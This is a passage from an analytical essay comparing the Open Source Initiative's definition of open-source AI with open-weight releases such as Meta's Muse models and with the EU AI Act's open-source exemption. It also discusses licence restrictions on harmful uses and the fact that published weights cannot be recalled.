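*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Steen-James co-wrote, describes openness in practice as a spectrum. A spectrum can still have a threshold for "open source", just as an exam marked from 0 to 100 can have a pass mark. The paper mentions the Model Openness Framework, which grades models and put DeepSeek R1 in Class III because DeepSeek had released the weights and training methods but not the data. Meta's argument supports using grades like these, but not calling every grade "open source".

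The next argument is that disclosure is expensive for a model's developer. Meta gave a different reason, safety, when it declined to release Llama's training data. SiliconANGLE suspected that Meta feared copyright suits, and Andy Thurai, an analyst it interviewed, thought Meta didn't want rivals to use its models for free. OSI's compromise on data does little to reduce the risk of lawsuits, because a developer must still say where all the data came from.

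Maffulli told Davies that companies are especially unwilling to release the code that passes data through training, because "that's where the innovation happens". A company that spent heavily on such code has an ordinary commercial reason to keep it from rivals. Developers of any valuable program have the same reason, but the Open Source Definition has never exempted them from publishing source code on those grounds.

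Few people could afford to retrain a leading model even if they had its training code and data, so these are less valuable to most users. A university can still search the data for errors, though, or use the code to train a much smaller model.

### A standard that few models meet

Meta also argued, according to The Economist, that only a few models satisfied OSI's definition and that none was state of the art. It is still broadly right that few models qualify. The New Stack's *Open Source*, a review of trends in 2025, found that "very few AI projects fully qualify", and Joomla Community Magazine reported that OSI's policy analyst Jordan Maris has acknowledged the criticism that no major commercial release qualifies. But the claim that none is state of the art is too broad. Smith and colleagues cite Boltz-1, a model from MIT for predicting the structure of biological molecules, as state of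 the art and fully open, including its training data.

A definition can be useful even if few models meet it. Most commercial software failed the Open Source Definition in 1998, and that definition was useful because people could use it to identify the programs that were different. A better test is whether developers have changed what they do. Maffulli told Davies that Microsoft and Google had stopped using "open source" for models that didn't fully qualify, but that talks with Meta had been unsuccessful. In 2025 OSI also praised the releases of IBM's Granite and DeepSeek R1 for including more of their training code and infrastructure, but it offered no evidence that the definition was the cause.

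Other developers kept their restrictions. SiliconANGLE reported that Stability AI required businesses with over $1 million in annual revenue to buy a licence, and that Mistral limited commercial use of two new models. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes a licence for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, that restricts products with over 100 million active users.

Maffulli objected to such releases mainly because they make others dependent on the developer. He compared Meta to Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, which invite others to build on a platform they control, and told The Economist that Zuckerberg was "really bullying the industry to follow his lead". OSI calls Meta's use of the label "open source" open-washing. Brock made the same charge in 2025, after Meta sponsored a Linux Foundation study on the benefits of open-source AI and promoted it with Llama as the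 example. The charge is fair for Llama, whose licence fails even OSI's definition of open-source software. It is less fair to a developer that uses a standard open-source licence and says plainly that it is releasing only weights.

### What OSI's volunteers found

OSI's FAQ gives results for 12 systems from the tests that volunteers carried out during drafting.

| Result | Systems |
| --- | --- |
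| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The main problem with the models in the middle row is their licences. For Phi-2 and Mixtral, in the last row, the problem is more likely to be missing parts, because McDuff and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models among the families with open-source licences.

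OSI warns that these results "are not certifications of any kind". The volunteers tested drafts, and OSI later tightened the data clause, so a system that passed in the summer of 2024 might not satisfy the final text.

McDuff and colleagues write that very few models conform to the OSAID and that "OLMo 2 and Google T5 would not", but they give no reason. OSI passed T5 and an earlier version of OLMo, so only the statement about T5 directly contradicts its results. The paper describes the OSAID as requiring developers to release training data when possible, which is stricter than the definition's actual clause on data, but that wouldn't obviously exclude OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its data. The "not" in "would not" could be a slip, since the sentence offers the two models as examples right after saying that few conform. An unexplained remark in a paper about licences is weak evidence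 against OSI's result.

### OLMo and Muse Spark Open

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, illustrate the difference between full documentation and open weights. The OLMo column below combines what OSI and McDuff and colleagues report about the model family. The Muse Spark Open column follows Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

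| Requirement | OLMo | Muse Spark Open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data information | full training dataset | none in the announcement |
| Code | code for training and running the model | tools for running and tuning it, but no mention of training code |
| Parameters | weights and checkpoints, with Apache 2.0 for the weights | weights, under Meta's own licence with "limited commercial terms" |

On this evidence, OLMo meets all three requirements. Muse Spark Open appears to fail the parameters requirement regardless of what else Meta publishes. Meta writes that its terms let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some must pay or ask permission.

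The release still gives users a lot. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers, so a small firm could use it for programming without sending its code to anyone. Meta also describes the model accurately, calling it "open-weight" throughout the announcement and using "open-source" only for somebody else's app.

Two months earlier, Meta had released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, with the opposite strengths. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that its weights were under Apache 2.0, so the licence was no obstacle. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained it on material generated by its proprietary Muse Spark models. To satisfy the OSAID, Meta would have to publish data information on that material. Even then, somebody rebuilding the model might need access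 to Muse Spark to generate similar material. Version 1.0 of the OSAID has no specific rule for data generated by a closed model.

### OSI's position in 2026

By September 2026 many businesses were publicly defending open weights, and OSI partly supported them. Steen-James agreed that open weights widen access to advanced AI and keep the market competitive, and said the case for them over closed models was clear. But she maintained that they offer only some of the four freedoms, "and only to a certain degree". OSI's tone was friendlier than it had been toward Llama, but its standard for open-source AI had not changed.

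Steen-James's statement that open-weight models "don't share any other model components" is too sweeping, given OSI's praise for DeepSeek R1 a year earlier. Her main example also supports a stricter standard than OSI's. Researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it. She wrote that this was possible only because OLMo was open source AI. But the researchers used the full dataset and the checkpoints, and a developer can meet version 1.0 of the definition without releasing either.

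## What the definition does in AI regulation and what it says about safety

A developer's legal duties under the EU's AI Act depend partly on whether its model counts as open source. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both AI products and the models inside them, but relaxes some rules for free and open-source AI. A company that stretches the term "open source" can therefore gain an exemption as well as good publicity. When OSI released the definition, Maffulli told Euronews (2024) that regulators "are watching and are already regulating".

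### What the AI Act exempts

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A chatbot app is a system, and the language model that writes its answers is a general-purpose model.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or have transparency duties. Chatbots, for instance, must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). The Act imposes few requirements on systems outside these three categories, so the exemption makes little difference.

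The exemption for models matters more. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers, meaning the companies or groups that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 54 adds a fifth for providers based outside the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from three of these five duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
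| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | lifted | applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | lifted | applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | lifted | applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | applies | applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | applies | applies |

EU lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. According to Recital 102, open-source models can contribute to research and economic growth, and they count as highly transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. But lawmakers added in Recital 104 that such a release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about compliance with copyright law, so the Act still requires the copyright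 policy and the training summary.

Open-source models with systemic risk get no exemption because openness alone doesn't make a dangerous model safe. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists "loss of control over the model" among these risks. Providers must test such models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

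Under Recital 103, a developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model or making money from it in certain other ways. Putting the model on a public repository doesn't count as making money.

### The Commission's conditions for a licence

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it will apply these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

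The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider may require credit and may require people who pass the model on to keep the same terms. It may also verify users' identities for security, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The Commission lists four kinds of restriction that disqualify a licence:

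- allowing only non-commercial or research use
- forbidding people to distribute the model
- requiring another licence once a product has a certain number of users
- requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses

The third would rule out terms like Llama's.

The exemption also has strict rules on making money from the model. A provider may sell optional support or a premium version, but it can't require people to buy support to get the model. It also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows visitors paid advertisements there. Requiring users to provide personal data counts as payment too, unless the provider needs the data only for security.

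The guidelines are less clear about harmful uses. The Commission first says a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from those on credit and onward distribution. Four paragraphs later, it permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria. The second passage reads like an exception to the first, but the Commission gives no example of an acceptable term.

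### How the Act's test differs from the OSAID

In *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), Yaniv Benhamou and Michel Reymond, legal scholars at the University of Geneva, found that the two definitions matched "rather closely" on the freedoms a licence must grant, but noted that OSI asks for more information about training data. They wrote this before the Commission issued its guidelines.

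| Point | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | OSAID 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | any purpose, with proportionate safety limits allowed | any purpose |
| Modifying and sharing | required | required |
| Weights | public | available under OSI-approved terms |
| Architecture | public information about it | included in the code |
| Training code | not required | complete code required |
| Training data | a public summary, as a separate duty | data information |
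| Models with systemic risk | no exemption | same rules as for any other model |
| Who decides | the Commission and the courts | the developer, since OSI approves only legal terms |

Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 2.4 × 10²³ in total. That is above the 10²³ operations at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, and far below the threshold for systemic risk. The company publishes the weights free of charge under Apache 2.0. It also describes the architecture, what the model can and can't do, and how to build it into a product.

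This release could meet the Act's test. The company would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, but it could keep its training code and data-filtering methods secret. If it did, the release would fail the OSAID's requirements for both code and data information. The summary wouldn't meet the data requirement, because OSI also asks how the developer selected, labelled and processed the data.

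The company would also have to report less to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an open-source provider can skip the technical documentation on the training process, the data, the computing power and the energy used. A developer that met the OSAID would already have published much of this, but a company that meets only the Act's test can be exempt from reporting information it hasn't published anywhere.

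A model can also meet the OSAID but not qualify for the Act's exemption. By the same estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Such a model would presumably pose a systemic risk, so the company would lose the exemption even if it published everything OSI asks for. A smaller developer could lose the exemption by offering a fully documented model only on its own website, next to paid advertisements.

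Medicine, OSI's usual reason for letting developers withhold data, hardly matters for this exemption. The Commission doesn't count a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a model that only detects pneumonia isn't general-purpose either, so its developer never had the duties that Article 53(2) lifts. The copyright argument matters more, because general-purpose models learn from huge collections of other people's work.

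### OSI's influence in Brussels

Maffulli has claimed that the definition helped OSI shape how regulators interpret the Act. The definition can't have shaped the exemption itself, because the Act dates from June 2024 and version 1.0 of the definition from that October. OSI said in its 2025 conference report that the needs of regulators, particularly in the EU, had affected how it wrote the definition.

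Jordan Maris, OSI's policy analyst in Brussels, claimed on OSI's forum to have created the Act's open-source exemption while working for the EU. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, a set of slides for an OSI meeting, Maris called the result "an imprecise exemption" that companies had exploited for open-washing. The slides include a conversation in which an adviser to a member of the European Parliament tells OSI that lawmakers have added the exemption and now wonder what open-source AI is.

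Maris argued that lawmakers had heard only two serious answers, Meta's and OSI's. Meta's was attractive because treating open weights as open source removes the legal problems with training data. Maris also warned against requiring developers to release all their training data. If one copyrighted image turned up in a dataset, every model trained on it could stop being open source, and their developers could face new duties under the Act. That would be a serious problem if the EU adopted such a rule, but the present exemption doesn't depend on releasing the data.

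The best evidence of OSI's influence comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The first two drafts required acceptable use policies, which list what users may not do with a model, and a ban on certain uses. OSI explained in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* that open-source developers couldn't comply, because an open-source licence can't forbid particular fields of use. OSI raised the problem after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the chairs with like-minded organisations. The third draft, in March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open-source AI from prohibiting certain uses. OpenForum Europe also reported that the third draft had fixed both problems.

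On the forum, Maris said acceptable use policies make sense when a company runs the model as a service, but are "pretty much unenforceable" when people run it on their own computers. Maris also saw no point in repeating existing legal restrictions in every licence. The third draft made the policies optional for closed models too, which was more than OSI needed. One forum member expected the big companies that make those models to be "extremely happy".

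OSI probably helped bring about this change, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it. But its objection rested on the sixth criterion of the Open Source Definition, which is decades older than the OSAID. The Commission's rejection of user limits agrees with OSI's criticism of Llama, but the older definition already excluded those terms too.

The OSAID adds requirements for training code and data information, neither of which the Commission requires for the exemption. The Commission's guidance on open source doesn't mention OSI or the OSAID. It also repeats the lawmakers' reason for keeping the training summary requirement, which is that an open-source release may reveal little about the data. A model that met the OSAID would have to reveal a lot about its data, so the Commission has a weaker standard in mind.

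If lawmakers adopted version 1.0, they might not get the rule OSI has described to them, because the clause on data is weaker than OSI's accounts of it. According to Maris's slides, the definition "mandates the sharing of all training data" that a developer can legally and technically share. Maffulli (2025) gave a similar account in *An Introduction to the Open Source AI definition*, a talk at FOSDEM in a session on European legislation. Asked a question afterward, Maffulli pointed to the requirement for complete code and added that OSI "ran out of time in October".

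When a critic on the forum made a similar argument, Maris replied that releasing the data is almost always easier than writing adequate data information, which takes a lot of work. Maris knew of no system that met the OSAID without releasing its dataset. The critic still expected companies to look for the least demanding way to comply. Legal benefits would strengthen that incentive, so the first few compliant systems are a poor guide to what companies would do if the OSAID became law.

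### The rules in late 2026

The EU delayed part of the Act in 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that the law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027–2028. The Commission's text of Article 53 from 27 July 2026 marks no change to the model exemption.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so a provider that wrongly claims the exemption now risks a fine. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

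Developers have said little publicly about the Act so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for material created up to early September 2026, including more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications. They found only about 1,500 records that mentioned the Act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible for it and rarely explained how anyone had achieved it. Some developers may comply without mentioning the Act, so the search measures public discussion better than compliance.

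In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) warned that companies might use the open-source exemption while keeping key details secret, which would comply with the law's wording but defeat its purpose. They had little direct evidence of this yet. The hypothetical company above could easily do it, though its savings would be modest because the exemption mainly removes paperwork.

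The OSAID could still enter EU policy through public funding. *Europe and Open Source AI* (August 2026) recommends that the EU use the OSAID as a minimum standard for projects it funds and reward those that are more open. The report calls the definition of open-source AI "unsettled" but says Europe should go ahead anyway. A funding rule would suit the OSAID better than the Act does, because an agency could ask applicants for the code and data information before paying them.

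### OSI in Washington

OSI's policy work in the United States has also covered open-weight models. Maffulli's remarks to a government agency in February 2024 were mainly about the confused use of "open source". In September 2026, OSI and the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University for which OSI leads on policy, backed calls for the country to develop more open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). They called for more investment and for cooperation between industry, universities and government.

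OSI's case rests on competition, lower costs and local control, so it applies to open weights as well as to open-source AI. In the announcement, OSI presents both as alternatives to closed models and doesn't ask the government to adopt the OSAID. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it gives US officials less reason to care about the difference between open weights and open-source AI.

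### Licences that forbid harmful uses

The OSAID gives everyone the right to use a system for any purpose and sets no safety conditions. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative calls the responsible development and use of AI "a separate conversation" that includes government regulation. It adds that the definition does not prevent developers from following their own ethical principles.

Some developers want licences to help prevent harmful uses. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) typically forbid unlawful uses such as discrimination and defamation. Benhamou and Reymond also describe Google's separate policy for its Gemma 2 model, whose prohibitions include spam, the unlicensed practice of a profession and sexually explicit content. They conclude that the OSAID is incompatible with RAIL terms.

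Suppose a developer releases an image model, and a company uses it to sell fake nude pictures of real people. An ordinary open-source licence gives the developer no grounds to object to this use, but with a RAIL licence the developer could sue or ask the company's web host to act. This matters most where the use is harmful but legal, a case that Maris's point about restrictions that are already law doesn't cover.

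However, use restrictions are nearly useless against anonymous abusers. Somebody who plans a crime is unlikely to obey a licence, and the developer may never find out who they are. Restrictions are most useful against identifiable businesses, although the unsettled copyright status of weights makes any lawsuit less certain. Broad bans can also catch useful work. A ban on generating spam, read literally, could stop a security firm from making examples to train a spam filter.

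The Commission's guidelines leave room for narrow restrictions of this kind. A licence that barred only a few seriously dangerous uses might keep the EU exemption, but OSI still wouldn't accept it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't delete other people's copies, and users can fine-tune away the safety training. OSI argued against acceptable use policies on the same grounds, saying that users could remove or ignore the restrictions. If nobody can enforce limits after release, the decision to release becomes more important.

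OSI argues that openness makes AI systems easier to check. In its 2025 conference report, it argued that people who build on a model need information about its training to look for bias, safety problems and data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the training data. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* similarly argues that open software, datasets and models let more people study AI's shortcomings.

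This is a good argument for publishing more than the weights. A release that meets the OSAID gives researchers more to work with than an open-weight one, though neither can be recalled. The code and data information also add some risk, because they could help somebody build a similar model. Better auditing doesn't help much if researchers find a dangerous ability only after thousands of people have downloaded the model. The OSAID doesn't oblige anyone to release a model, so a developer can avoid that risk by keeping the model closed and giving up the label.

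Maffulli has spoken about AI risk mainly when objecting to restrictions. In the FOSDEM talk, he said some companies wanted people to accept conditions because AI systems are supposedly so powerful that "they can kill us all", a claim he described as "rhetoric". He called accepting such restrictions "a trap", but didn't assess how likely a catastrophe was. He accepted that governments should regulate powerful systems capable of "breaking things", but said "the deployment is what needs to be regulated, not the development", and he didn't want to turn developers into police.

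Maffulli opened the same talk with the real case of a father who had photographed his naked child to show a doctor. An automated system had flagged the picture as child abuse. He treated this as a bug and asked what people would need to fix it. The OSAID is a reasonable answer to that question, because finding the cause of such a mistake requires the code and information about the data.

The AI Act doesn't follow his division between development and deployment. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Regulating only deployment would work for a hospital or a bank, which the authorities can find and inspect, but it would be much harder to apply to a person who runs downloaded weights at home.
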